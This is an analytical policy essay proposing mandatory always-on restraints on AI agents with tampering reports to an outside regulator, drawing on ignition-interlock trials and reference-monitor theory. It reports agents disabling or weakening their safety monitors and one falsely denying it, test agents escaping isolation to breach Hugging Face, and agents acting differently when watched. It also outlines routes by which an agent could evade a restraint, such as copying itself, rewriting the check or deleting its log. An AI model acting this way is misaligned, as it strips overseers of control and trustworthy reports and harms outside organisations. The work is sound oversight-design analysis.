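# Compulsory always-on restraints on AI agents, with tampering reported to an outside body

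## The proposal and the parties to it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as making payments, sending messages or deleting files, with little step-by-step human direction. Companies already use agents widely to write software and conduct business (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026), and individuals use them for everyday personal tasks. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may have sent a mistaken payment before anyone looks.

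One possible legal response would have three parts. An organisation that runs an agent would have to keep a technical restraint active whenever the agent is working. If a person or the agent itself tried to disable the restraint, a report would go to a body outside the organisation. A liability rule would settle in advance whether the organisation or the agent's supplier pays when the restraint malfunctions. Road law has a similar requirement in the ignition interlock, a breath tester wired to a car's starter. Unlike a car, some AI agents can edit the software around them, so they might be able to alter the restraint themselves.

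### A purchasing agent under restraint

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, supplies a case simple enough to test the idea on. A company gives an agent the job of buying supplies. The agent can search catalogues, compare quotes and draft purchase orders. It may order only from approved suppliers, and a human must approve any purchase above EUR 5,000. (The figure is Koch's illustration; no standard prescribes it.)

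The restraint sits between the agent and the ordering system. When the agent proposes an order, the restraint compares the supplier with the approved list and the amount with the limit. It then lets the order through, blocks it or holds it for a human. This check happens outside the agent's reasoning, unlike an instruction to use approved suppliers, which the agent might misread or override.

Software can check both rules automatically, because the supplier and the price are visible before the order leaves and neither rule requires judgement. Koch's case also includes a requirement that the ranking of suppliers stay fair and contestable. He rates that one a poor candidate for automatic checking because nobody can write "fair" as a precise test. For the same reason, a law can far more easily require a restraint to enforce a spending limit than to enforce good sense.

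### What an always-on restraint is not

Suppose the agent drafts a EUR 8,000 order to a supplier that is not on the list. A working restraint stops the order before it is sent. Companies and governments have several other safeguards, and each would handle that order differently.

A kill switch stops a system only when someone uses it. Two members of the US House introduced a kill-switch bill in July 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies. That might help with an agent that is out of control, but it is poorly suited to dealing with a single bad order given to an agent, because someone has to notice the order in time and stopping the agent also stops all its permitted work.

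Testing before release would have shown the company how the agent handled the test orders, but it gives the company no way to intervene in the order on the screen today. A good score also may not predict how the agent behaves in use, because research that Gardhouse and colleagues cite indicates that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise.

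An ordinary log would record the EUR 8,000 order and help an auditor reconstruct it, but only after the money had gone. Live monitoring is faster, but someone still has to act on the alert. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that in an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026, the monitoring system flagged an agent about 15 minutes after it had reached an outside service it should not have used. A human reviewer started work three minutes later, but the run went on for roughly two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI's remedy included new controls that block such access automatically, in effect adding a restraint to the monitoring.

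The remaining safeguard is the written usage policy, which tells people what the agent may do but does not constrain the agent itself. Koch observes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its deployed agent still lacks meaningful controls when it acts. He also says that live checks alone cannot usually make a badly scoped agent with broad access to tools safe. The restraint would supplement these other safeguards and rely on some of them, since tests show whether it works and logs record what it did.

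The duty would be "always-on", applying to every action the agent takes while it works, because a company can use a good safeguard nearly everywhere and still lack it in the one run where it is needed. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

### What the report and the liability rule add

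Without a reporting requirement, a company that finds a restraint inconvenient can turn it off without anyone outside knowing. Reporting is meant to deter this. It also means that someone outside the company reviews its alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that drew OpenAI staff's attention to suspicious activity by agents being tested. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, and in July agents from OpenAI's tests broke into another company's systems. An outside reviewer might have made the same decision, but would have had no stake in finishing the evaluation and would have had the alert on file when the next one came.

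The reporting requirement in turn depends on the restraint, which gives it a specific trigger. If companies only had to tell the regulator when something went wrong with their AI, the rule would be vague, and they could argue for weeks about whether an event was serious enough. Requiring them to report any attempt to disable the restraint is much narrower, and the report can come before any harm.

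The liability rule covers malfunctions, which are unintended failures of the restraint. In a missed stop, the restraint lets through an action it should have blocked, such as the EUR 8,000 order. In a false stop, it blocks permitted work, perhaps because an approved supplier has changed its name and the list still has the old one. Both kinds of failure cost money. A purchasing company that bears the whole cost of false stops has a continuing reason to weaken the restraint, and the company that built the restraint has less reason to build a good one if it never pays for missed stops.

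Courts would struggle to apply such a rule without records. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that existing legal processes cannot trace the evidence well enough to identify who should answer for an agent's actions. They add that strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, could deter companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage the exposure. They propose their own technical architecture, so they have an interest in existing processes looking inadequate. Still, their point about evidence applies to any liability rule. To decide whether the EUR 8,000 went missing through a defect or sabotage, a court needs to know whether the restraint was running and whether anyone had interfered with it. The restraint can record this, and a copy held by an outside body is harder to alter afterwards.

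The parts of the proposal can also conflict. A company that reports tampering by its own staff may provide the evidence that makes it liable, which gives it a reason not to report.

### The parties

Six parties matter to the duty. In the purchasing example they look like this:

| Party | Who it is in the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI laboratory whose model does the agent's reasoning | The model's general behaviour |
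| Vendor | The software company that supplies the agent, the restraint or both | The restraint's design and updates |
| Operator | The company that buys its supplies through the agent | The approved list, the spending limit, the agent's logins |
| User | The employee who asks the agent for a new laptop | The request |
| People affected | Suppliers, staff waiting for parts, anyone whose systems the agent reaches | Usually nothing |
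| Outside body | The regulator, or an organisation it appoints, independent of operator and vendor | The response to a tampering report |

The EU's AI Act divides the commercial roles in much the same way, into model providers, system providers and deployers (its term for operators). One company can hold several roles, and the restraint and the agent may come from different vendors.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that model providers generally have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers better understand the setting in which the agent works. A model developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once a customer connects its model to particular tools. Gardhouse and colleagues also point to American experience in which software providers shifted the management of risk onto end-users, and they warn about responsibility that is "decoupled from practical control". A purchasing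 company could easily end up in that position if its contract makes it answerable for a check whose code it has never seen. The operator decides when the agent runs, so it is the natural party to keep the restraint switched on, but it is much less suited to answer for a flaw in the design.

### Five who might tamper

Tampering means a deliberate attempt to disable, weaken, deceive or bypass the restraint. Five parties could try it, for different reasons.

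The agent may tamper with a restraint while trying to finish a task. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, two OpenAI agents on internal coding jobs in October 2026 weakened the monitoring that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour, and one of them then wrongly claimed it had not. Those agents weakened a monitor rather than a restraint, but a purchasing agent with access to its own settings could drop the approval step in a similar way. The word "deliberate" doesn't fit the OpenAI case well, because OpenAI said that the agents had read routine instructions as permission, and it could not say whether they were overzealous or inclined to avoid oversight. A reporting duty that depended on the agent's intent would therefore be hard to apply.

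The operator has the clearest motive to tamper with the restraint. Koch writes that safety which destroys usability "will be bypassed in practice", and a purchasing manager whose production line is waiting for parts might give the agent a second login that skips the check. The operator also has legitimate reasons to change the restraint, such as the frequent need to add suppliers and revise limits, so any statute would have to define which changes count as tampering.

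A user who wants a EUR 9,000 machine without asking for approval could have the agent order it in two halves of EUR 4,500. Users have exploited agents in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, and employees persuaded it to give them steep discounts. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, a later version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Those users influenced the agent's judgement. Persuasion would not work on a restraint that operates outside that judgement, but the split order would still get past a check that examines each order separately.

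An outside attacker might add a sham company to the approved list or take over the agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from a US government centre found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In certain circumstances, these flaws could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session. The testers' demonstration attack succeeded about half the time.

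The vendor, finally, might loosen the check in a software update because customers keep complaining about blocked orders. The operator might never notice.

The operator and the vendor are also the two parties most likely to hold the restraint's records, which is the main reason for sending tampering reports to an outside body.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the incident had happened during model evaluation. The research institute METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic have since acknowledged that their models also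 accessed real computer systems without authorisation. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that these three companies traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments. Some of the disclosures came late, and the EU's AI Office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). In September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). California sued OpenAI in November.

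Nearly all of this happened in testing, which differs from deployed use in ways that matter for the duty. The models in OpenAI's tests ran with reduced safeguards and were prompted to attempt advanced attacks (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*), and nobody sets up a purchasing agent that way. The July incident is therefore good evidence of what agents can do but weak evidence of how often a deployed one would try. The October coding jobs come closer to deployed use, since those agents were doing ordinary work for OpenAI's own staff, but we can't calculate a rate from two cases without knowing how many jobs went normally.

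The distinction may matter little to the people affected. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a smaller episode, in which an Anthropic model that was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam.

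Whoever drafts the duty has to decide whether an agent under test counts as "working". If it does not, the duty would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. If it does, developers will object that they cannot measure a dangerous capability without lowering some safeguards. That objection is fair for the model's own refusals but much weaker for the barrier around the test. In July, however, OpenAI had controls to isolate the agents from the internet, and the agents got past them. Including tests would probably have done more to get an early report to an outside body than to contain the agents. The liability rule would have had little effect, because OpenAI was the developer, vendor and operator, and the injured party was a company outside the arrangement.

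## How ignition interlocks work as a complete regime

American states have required drink-drivers to use a restraint of this kind for about forty years. An ignition interlock keeps a car from starting until the driver gives a sober breath sample, and it records attempts to get round it. In many states a public agency receives that record and can penalise the driver. Colorado had the first programme in 1985, according to AAMVA's *Ignition Interlock Program Best Practices Guide* (2018), a handbook from the association of American and Canadian motor vehicle agencies. Every state now has some form of interlock law. Researchers have run randomised trials of interlock programmes, so there is decent evidence on which parts of the regime matter.

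### From the breath test to the penalty

Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, an entry in a registry of tested crime-prevention programmes, lists four parts of the device: a breath sensor linked to a control unit in the engine compartment, a tamper-proof mounting, a data recorder and a system for retests. The driver blows into the sensor, and a small computer compares the alcohol level with a preset limit, usually 0.02 grams per decilitre. The engine will not start if the reading is above the limit or the driver gives no sample.

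The set point is well below 0.08, the level at which driving becomes illegal in most states. The *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), counts about 2.66 million blocked starts in 2025, and in roughly 87% of them the driver was under 0.08. Those stops were still correct, because the interlock condition forbids these drivers to start the car at that level. Some stops are false, though. The vendor Intoxalock says that alcohol left in the mouth causes some failed tests, and that a retest then gives a clean reading. MADD's total presumably includes some of these, along with repeated attempts by the same driver, so it doesn't measure how many drunken journeys the devices prevented.

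A driver who starts sober may drink during the journey, so the interlock also requires samples while the car is moving, generally every 10 to 15 minutes. The driver has several minutes to leave traffic before giving each sample. If the driver fails one of these rolling retests, the device records the failure and the horn or lights may go off, but Intoxalock says that the car keeps running. Cutting the engine on a motorway would be dangerous. The interlock therefore restrains drivers only when they start the car, and after that it monitors them. An agent restraint built the same way would check the agent at launch and only log what it did afterwards, which would not meet a duty that covers every action.

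*Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* explains that designers added the data recorder to catch drivers who cheated by starting the engine without a breath test. The recorder is now the basis for general supervision of drivers. One device stores about 2,500 breath tests in a typical year. The driver must also take the car to the vendor for calibration and inspection, and a state may treat a missed appointment as a violation.

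Suppose a driver in Arizona disconnects the interlock one night and starts the car without blowing. The device has failed as a restraint, but the recorder logs the start, the time and the missing test. Arizona requires the manufacturer to send usage reports electronically to the state's Motor Vehicle Division, and the Arizona Department of Transportation says that violations go in daily. If the reports show tampering or circumvention, the division notifies the driver that it is extending the interlock requirement by six to twelve months. (Arizona passed two more interlock laws in June 2026, which may have changed the details.)

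The manufacturer makes this report without the driver's involvement. The agency that receives it can impose the penalty itself and doesn't have to wait for a crash or an arrest.

The process is less uniform in practice. *Interlock Data Utilization* (Taylor, Voas and colleagues, 2017), which examined nine states for the federal road safety agency, found 10 to 12 companies selling interlocks, with an average state certifying five or six. Each company had its own report format and its own way of filtering the data for violations. An agency usually saves money by relying on the vendor's filtering, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this may create a conflict of interest. Even where vendors upload data automatically, the agency needs many staff to verify violations and handle appeals.

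### What counts as tampering

States have not settled on one meaning of a violation. Arizona's description of its programme names tampering and circumvention separately, then adds failure to comply and "certain other violations". A wider list appears in GHSA's *Impact of Compliance-Based Removal Laws on Alcohol-Impaired Driving Recidivism* (2023), a study for the association of state highway safety offices that reviewed the laws of all the states. Depending on the state, a violation may include:

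- tampering with the device, bypassing it, or trying to do either
- removing it without permission
- covering the camera, on devices that have one
- asking someone else to blow into it
- driving a car that has no interlock
- missing a retest or a service appointment
- trying to start the car after drinking

The first four are tampering in the sense used here, because the driver disables the restraint or feeds it false input. Driving another car bypasses the restraint without altering it, and leaves no record in its log. A driver who misses an appointment may simply have forgotten it. A failed start means the interlock worked as designed.

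The consequences differ as much as the definitions. When Taylor and colleagues wrote, Colorado released drivers early after four consecutive months without a violation, while Washington required only that the last four months be free of failed breath tests. A failed test in the second month would have delayed a driver's early release in Colorado but had no effect under Washington's rule.

Punishing a failed start makes some sense for a convicted drink-driver, because the attempt shows that he would have driven after drinking. Punishing a purchasing agent for proposing an order to an unapproved supplier makes much less sense, since the proposal may be a routine error. If blocked orders were reported to the outside body along with tampering, it could miss the serious reports among the trivial ones. The operator would also have a reason to loosen the check so that it blocked fewer orders.

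### The Maryland trials

*Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses*, by Beck, Rauch and colleagues, reported the first randomised trial in 1999. The trial followed 1,387 Maryland drivers who had lost their licences after repeated alcohol offences. A medical board had since recommended them for relicensing. For one year, 698 of them, chosen at random, were allowed to drive only cars with an interlock. The other 689 got the state's usual terms, which mostly meant reporting to a probation monitor.

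During that year, 17 drivers in the interlock group (2.4%) committed an alcohol-related traffic violation, against 46 in the control group (6.7%), a reduction in risk of about 64% (95% confidence interval 37% to 79%). The benefit did not last into the following year, when drivers could remove the device. The rates were then 3.5% for the interlock group and 2.6% for the controls, a difference small enough to be chance.

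The 64% figure measures the effect of the whole programme, not of the device alone. Only 57% of the interlock group simply had one installed. Another 23% signed a waiver saying they would drive only interlock-equipped cars, 7% did one and then the other, and 14% never complied and stayed suspended. Beck and colleagues counted all of them in the group they had been assigned to. That is the right way to test a law, since any law has to deal with people who don't comply, but the result can't show how well the breath test works on the people who take it.

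Looking only at drivers who installed the device doesn't isolate its effect, because those drivers chose to install it. In the 1999 trial, 2 of the 158 drivers who signed the waiver reoffended in the first year, about 1.3%, compared with roughly 2.5% of those with a device. This difference doesn't show that the waiver works better than the device, since people who sign because they have no car have fewer chances to drive drunk.

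A second Maryland trial shows how inaccurate such comparisons can be. Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions*, randomly assigned 1,927 repeat offenders to a two-year interlock restriction or to the usual terms. Drivers who installed the device had 0.49 times the control group's risk of reoffending, and those who failed to comply had 1.31 times the risk. Comparing installers with non-compliers would therefore suggest that the interlock reduced the risk by about 63%. The randomised comparison gave 36%, or 31% without statistical adjustment. The same calculation for the 1999 trial understates the effect, giving 50% where the randomised result was 64%.

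### What happens when nobody reads the log

The two trials had the same state, the same agency and similar drivers, yet the programme's effect during the restriction fell from 64% in the first to 36% in the second. Rauch and colleagues attribute most of the drop to weaker supervision. In the first trial, the Motor Vehicle Administration watched compliance closely and suspended drivers who broke the rules or referred them to the medical board. By the second, the staff had changed completely and there was almost no enforcement. The agency did not sanction drivers who disconnected the interlock, refused retests or repeatedly blew over the legal limit, and at the end of the two years it sent them a letter of congratulation.

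This explanation is plausible, but the comparison between the two trials was not randomised. In the second trial, 22% of the interlock group failed to comply, compared with 14% in the first, and Maryland lowered its legal alcohol limit from 0.10 to 0.08 while the second trial was running. Rauch and colleagues think the extra non-compliers cannot be the main cause, because the effect also weakened among drivers who installed the device. They could not rule out changes in policing.

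The weaker programme still did some good and, unlike the stricter one, had an effect after the restriction ended. Over the next two years, the interlock group's risk was 26% lower than the control group's. Rauch and colleagues suggest that drivers may have learned a habit from two years of failed starts that they could not learn in one. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and most other studies find that the benefit disappears once the device is removed. Taylor and colleagues cite biomarker evidence that drivers drink as much as before while they have an interlock, which would explain why the benefit does not last.

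A third Maryland trial, reported in *The Effects of Closer Monitoring on Driver Compliance with Interlock Restrictions* (Zador, Ahlin and colleagues, 2011), tested supervision directly. It involved 2,168 repeat offenders, all in the state's interlock programme. Research staff closely monitored one group, while the other got the agency's standard monitoring. Both groups were under the same restriction, so any difference between them came from the monitoring. The outcomes came from the data recorders and included failed tests, refused retests and disconnections per thousand engine starts.

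Each month, drivers in the closely monitored group received a warning if their performance was poor and congratulations if it was good. Taylor and colleagues report that this reduced lockouts, when the device refuses to start the car. This is good evidence that drivers respond when someone reads the log and gives them feedback, but weaker evidence about safety, because a driver can reduce lockouts by drinking less before driving or by borrowing a car without an interlock.

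Drivers may evade an interlock by borrowing a car without one. Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Ignition Interlock Pilot Program Evaluation 2012* (2018) found that drivers who made fewer attempts to start their interlock-equipped cars were more likely to reoffend, perhaps because some of them were driving other cars. The same evaluation found that reoffending was 26% lower among second-time offenders with an interlock and 28% lower among those with three or more offences, but found no significant difference among first offenders.

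### Laws that tie removal to a clean record

Many states now require a driver to complete a period without violations before the interlock comes off. This rule, called compliance-based removal, makes the penalty for logged violations more or less automatic. The GHSA study compared two states that had such laws in 2016–2019 with two that did not. It measured the share of drivers who committed another drink-driving offence after an interlock was installed. A second measure also counted drivers who kept the device longer than required.

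| State | Compliance-based removal | New offence after installation | New offence or late removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Yes | 1.7% | 11.5% |
| Washington | Yes | 3.7% | 63.1% |
| Arkansas | No | 5.6% | 41.6% |
| Iowa | No | 6.0% | 48.0% |

The first measure favours the laws. The second is confused. It counts late removal as failure, but these laws are partly meant to delay removal, so a state scores worse for enforcing them. Late removal also has other causes, such as the difficulty of getting an appointment, which must account for much of the Arkansas figure.

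Neither column is strong evidence. The researchers chose the four states because they could supply data in time, and only about a third of the offenders had a usable installation record. The states also differ in many ways besides this law. An interlock vendor, which has a commercial interest in drivers keeping the device longer, paid for the study. GHSA calls the result correlational and a first step. A trial that randomly assigned whether a violation extends a driver's term would settle the matter, but nobody has run one.

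### The 67% and 26% figures

MADD's report says that interlocks reduce repeat offences by 67% compared with licence suspension alone, and that laws requiring them for all convicted drink-drivers reduce drunk-driving deaths by 26%. Both numbers come from real sources, but MADD states them more broadly than those sources support.

The 67% comes from a review of 15 studies by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It is the median fall in re-arrests after installation, compared with drivers whose licences were suspended, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. MADD's summary omits that the effect applies while the device is in the car. Re-arrests also reflect only a small fraction of drunk driving. Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a driver would have to drive drunk at least 200 times to be arrested once.

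The review relied mainly on studies without random assignment, so its results may again partly reflect who agrees to install an interlock. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a review of earlier reviews, rates the review at high risk of bias and calls the evidence for interlocks only "possibly beneficial", despite large and consistent effects across the studies. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, another overview, reports that the same review found no reduction in alcohol-related crashes.

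*Motor Vehicle Safety* traces the 26% figure to Teoh and colleagues, who compared state laws, not individual drivers, from 2001 to 2019. States with interlock laws for all offenders had 26% fewer drivers with a blood alcohol level over 0.08 involved in fatal crashes than states with no interlock law. Laws for repeat offenders were associated with a 9% reduction. The 26% is a reduction in these drivers, although MADD describes it as a reduction in deaths. An earlier study by Kaufman and Wiebe did count deaths, and found 15% fewer where the law covered all offenders.

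State-level studies can pick up effects that a study of individual drivers misses, such as people drinking less before driving because they fear getting an interlock. They can also pick up the effects of anything else that changed in those states at the same time. A fall of 15% or more would be impressive given how few offenders get the device. Taylor and colleagues estimate that about 20% of convicted drink-drivers got one in 2013, and MADD says that 37 states still allow at least some offenders to wait out the restriction and get their licence back without using one.

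The randomised trials are the safest guide for someone drafting a duty on AI agents. In those trials, Maryland's programme cut repeat violations by about half, slightly more or less depending on the trial, while the restriction was in force.

### What carries over to AI agents

The most transferable lesson is that someone with the power to act must read the record. Maryland's data recorders kept logging disconnections during the second trial, but no consequences followed. A law that required AI companies to send tampering reports but gave the outside body no staff to examine them would have the same problem and cost more.

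It also helps that the manufacturer does the reporting, not the driver. Similarly, the vendor of the purchasing agent's restraint would send reports without the operator's involvement. That works only if the vendor and the operator are separate companies, which they were not in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

A second login that skips the check is much like the borrowed car. In both cases the restraint is intact and its log looks clean, so an authority that reads only that log will miss the evasion. It would need to compare the log with other records, for example by checking the company's bank payments against the orders the restraint approved.

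Other parts of the regime fit AI agents badly. Interlocks mostly bind people with a drink-driving conviction, who accept the device so that they can drive again, whereas the duty on AI agents would bind companies that have done nothing wrong. Alcohol detection in all new cars would be a closer parallel in that respect. The standard penalty of six more months with the device would not work either, because an always-on restraint has no removal date to postpone. The sanction would have to be something else, such as a fine on the operator. One advantage of having no removal date is that the uncertainty about what happens after the device comes off, a major subject of interlock research, would not matter.

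Interlocks also enforce a single limit on breath alcohol, which a sensor can measure directly. The purchasing agent's EUR 5,000 limit is nearly as simple, but many things an operator might want to prevent are not. States and vendors still disagree about what counts as a violation even for breath alcohol, so disagreement over agents is likely to be worse.

The largest difference is that an AI agent may have ways to evade a restraint that a driver lacks. A driver can unplug the device, cover the camera or ask a friend to blow, all of which require someone in the car. An agent with broad enough permissions might copy itself without the restraint or rewrite the software that enforces it, and might also delete the log entry that recorded this. The success rates from Maryland are therefore weak evidence of how often a restraint would hold against an agent. The interlock's log is useful because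 it is hard for the driver to edit, and an agent's restraint would need to keep its log somewhere the agent has no permission to write.

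## How a restraint checks and blocks an agent's actions

A restraint on a purchasing agent must check every order the agent places, and whether an order should be allowed may depend on what the agent has already bought. This is harder than what an ignition interlock does, which is compare one breath reading with one limit. Computer scientists have worked on checks like this since the 1970s, originally to protect shared computers, and have developed a theory of which rules such checks can enforce. Measurements on AI agents are much newer and come mostly from test sets.

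### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent for a EUR 3,000 printer. The agent searches the catalogues, chooses a supplier and proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular values. This call contains the ordering function's name, the supplier's identifier and the price, but no order has been placed yet.

When an agent tries to order a printer, its tool call reaches the restraint before it reaches the ordering system. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes one way to do this, using a gateway between the agent and its tools. The company gives the gateway a signed document that lists the tools the agent may use, the permitted values for each, the period of validity and any spending quota. For the printer order, the gateway checks the supplier, the price and whether the agent may place orders at all.

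If everything matches, the order goes through. If the document marks this kind of order for confirmation, the gateway holds it for a human. The gateway refuses everything else, including orders that involve an expired permission or an unfamiliar tool, even if nobody thought to forbid them. Racioppi keeps language models out of the decision. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) give a good reason for this in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*: an auditor can't reproduce the check's decisions unless it always gives the same answer to the same inputs.

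A restraint can also change what the agent does next. In Koch's design, it could rewrite an action, for example by reducing the quantity in an order. Kaptein and colleagues would let it pause the agent and send it an explanation of the problem, after which the agent might find an approved supplier by itself. Their strictest response ends the whole task, while Racioppi's refuses only the one call. Ending the task would disrupt more work than necessary if an approved supplier had merely changed its name.

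When the restraint holds an order for human review, Racioppi's design shows the reviewer the rule that caused the hold next to the order. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests may approve them without really looking. Because the facts may change while the order waits, the restraint should check again before releasing it, but it shouldn't refuse an order just because the supplier has updated its phone number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) counts how often a guard blocks an action that was still fine after such a change.

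Finally, the restraint records the proposed call, the rules in force, the decision and the reason. It needs to do this for permitted orders too, because an order it should have blocked but didn't looks like any other permitted order in the log.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the requirements for a check that people can rely on. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried that a hostile user could write a program that altered the operating system and switched off its security controls. An AI agent that can edit the software around it poses much the same threat.

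The panel's solution was the reference monitor, a component that decides whether a program may access data. It must run on every access attempt, be protected from tampering, and be small enough for people to verify that it works.

A purchasing company could easily break each of these requirements. If the agent has a second login to the ordering system, the monitor does not run on every order. If the agent can edit the approved list, it can tamper with the monitor without touching its code. If the company uses a second language model to judge each order, nobody can verify the monitor as Anderson meant, because nobody can read through a language model and establish what it will do in every case.

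Anderson was also pessimistic about adding security to a finished system. Designers at the time had assumed that users were harmless, so their controls guarded only against accidents. Racioppi counts it as an advantage that companies can add his gateway without modifying the agent or its tools, but this is the kind of retrofit Anderson distrusted. The gateway can still work if the company also closes every other route to the ordering system, but not otherwise.

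Anderson also noted in the 1972 report that teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they had tried. Even if a team failed, he pointed out, the result would show only that the system's security was unknown. Similarly, an inspector who tries to get round an agent's restraint and fails learns something from the attempt, but can't conclude that the restraint is sound.

### Rules a monitor can enforce

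In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of a monitor that only watches a program and halts it when it is about to break a rule. He represented each run of the program as a trace, the full sequence of its actions, which may go on forever. A prefix is the part of a trace up to some step. The monitor has access only to the prefix so far and the next action. It has no information about what the program would do later or would have done in other circumstances.

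Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, which means that some bad event never happens. More exactly, every trace that breaks the rule must do so at a definite step, after which nothing can put it right. Let *P* be the set of traces that comply, σ a trace and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. The rule is a safety property if:

σ ∉ *P* implies that there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ.

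A monitor can enforce the rule "Never send an order to a supplier that is not on the list". Consider a trace in which the agent searches, compares prices and orders from an unlisted supplier. The trace breaks the rule as soon as it contains that order, and a later cancellation doesn't change that. The monitor can recognise the order when the agent proposes it and halt the agent before the order is sent.

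A restraint cannot enforce the rule "every approved request is eventually ordered" by halting the agent. An agent that has searched catalogues for three weeks without buying anything might still place the order tomorrow, so no record of its actions so far, however long, can prove that it has broken the rule. Halting the agent would guarantee that the order is never placed.

If the agent must place an order within five days, missing the deadline breaks the rule at a definite time, and Schneider counts such time limits as safety properties. But a monitor that can only halt the agent can't place the order, and Schneider notes that there are safety properties no such monitor can enforce. Later theoretical work showed that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce some further rules. A restraint with that power could place the overdue order itself, but it would then be a second purchasing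 system and much harder to verify.

Secrecy is difficult for another reason, which is that the monitor can check only what the agent wrote. Suppose the company does not want suppliers to work out its budget from the agent's messages. Whether a message gives the budget away depends partly on what the agent would have written if the budget had been different. The company can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages to suppliers once the agent has read the budget file. This prevents that leak but also stops harmless questions about delivery dates. Those stops would be correct under the stricter rule, just as blocking everything would satisfy every safety property, but the staff would find them as annoying as malfunctions.

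Schneider's test also leaves out some practical problems. "Never buy from a supplier that uses forced labour" is a safety property, but nothing in the tool call reveals the supplier's labour practices. Koch's ranking of rules accounts for this. A rule ranks higher for automatic checking when the restraint can observe the relevant facts before the action, the harm would be hard to undo and the outcome leaves clear evidence. Koch ranks the approved list and the spending limit highest, and gives a high-to-medium rating to a rule that limits the agent to the systems it needs for purchasing. Koch rates the requirement that every change be traceable and replayable medium to high, because the restraint can record events as they happen but someone has to review them afterwards.

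### Why the history matters

If the agent orders a second EUR 3,000 printer, a check that looks at one order at a time lets both through, as with the EUR 9,000 machine ordered in two halves. A restraint that keeps a running total would add the second order, reach EUR 6,000, and hold that order for a human.

A restraint that keeps a running total still fits Schneider's theory, because the monitor may use the whole sequence of actions so far in its decision. Basin (2012) gives history-dependent access rules as an example of what such monitors can enforce. Racioppi's quotas include limits on cumulative payments, which would catch the printers.

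Kaptein and colleagues build their framework on this point. They treat each rule as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and a record shared across the organisation's agents, and returns the probability that the action would break the rule. For a rule on total spending, that probability is either 0 or 1. Ordinary access permissions use only the agent's identity and the type of action, so they give the same result for both printer orders.

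The shared record matters when a company runs several purchasing agents. If two agents each order one printer, neither agent's own history shows a total above EUR 3,000. Kaptein and colleagues describe a product that keeps a shared record, made by Kyvvu, a company among their affiliations. They acknowledge that the product may miss violations when many agents act at once, because updates to the record take time to spread.

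Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action breaks at least one of several rules as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, where each *p* is the result for one rule. Seven rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.52, so a company that adds rules one by one could start blocking orders that no single rule would have blocked. The combined score also looks more exact than it is, because the Kyvvu product's numbers are severity ratings that nobody has yet calibrated against real violations.

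Someone must also choose the period over which the restraint totals orders. If it adds up a whole month, ordinary orders for desks and laptops will trigger it. If it starts again each morning, an employee can avoid the limit by ordering one printer today and a second tomorrow. Any total is an approximation, because it takes judgement to tell whether two orders belong to one purchase. The total also depends on an accurate order history, which the restraint should collect from sources that neither the agent nor an outsider can write to.

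### Where the restraint can sit

The restraint could intercept the order at several places between the model and the machine it runs on.

| Place | Who controls it | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | Model developer or cloud host | What the agent software does after the model replies |
| Agent software | Vendor, sometimes the operator | Actions by code that runs outside the software's normal tool functions |
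| Tool gateway | Operator or a separate vendor | Anything that reaches a system by another route, and steps inside a tool |
| Operating environment | Operator or cloud host | The business meaning of a file access or network connection |
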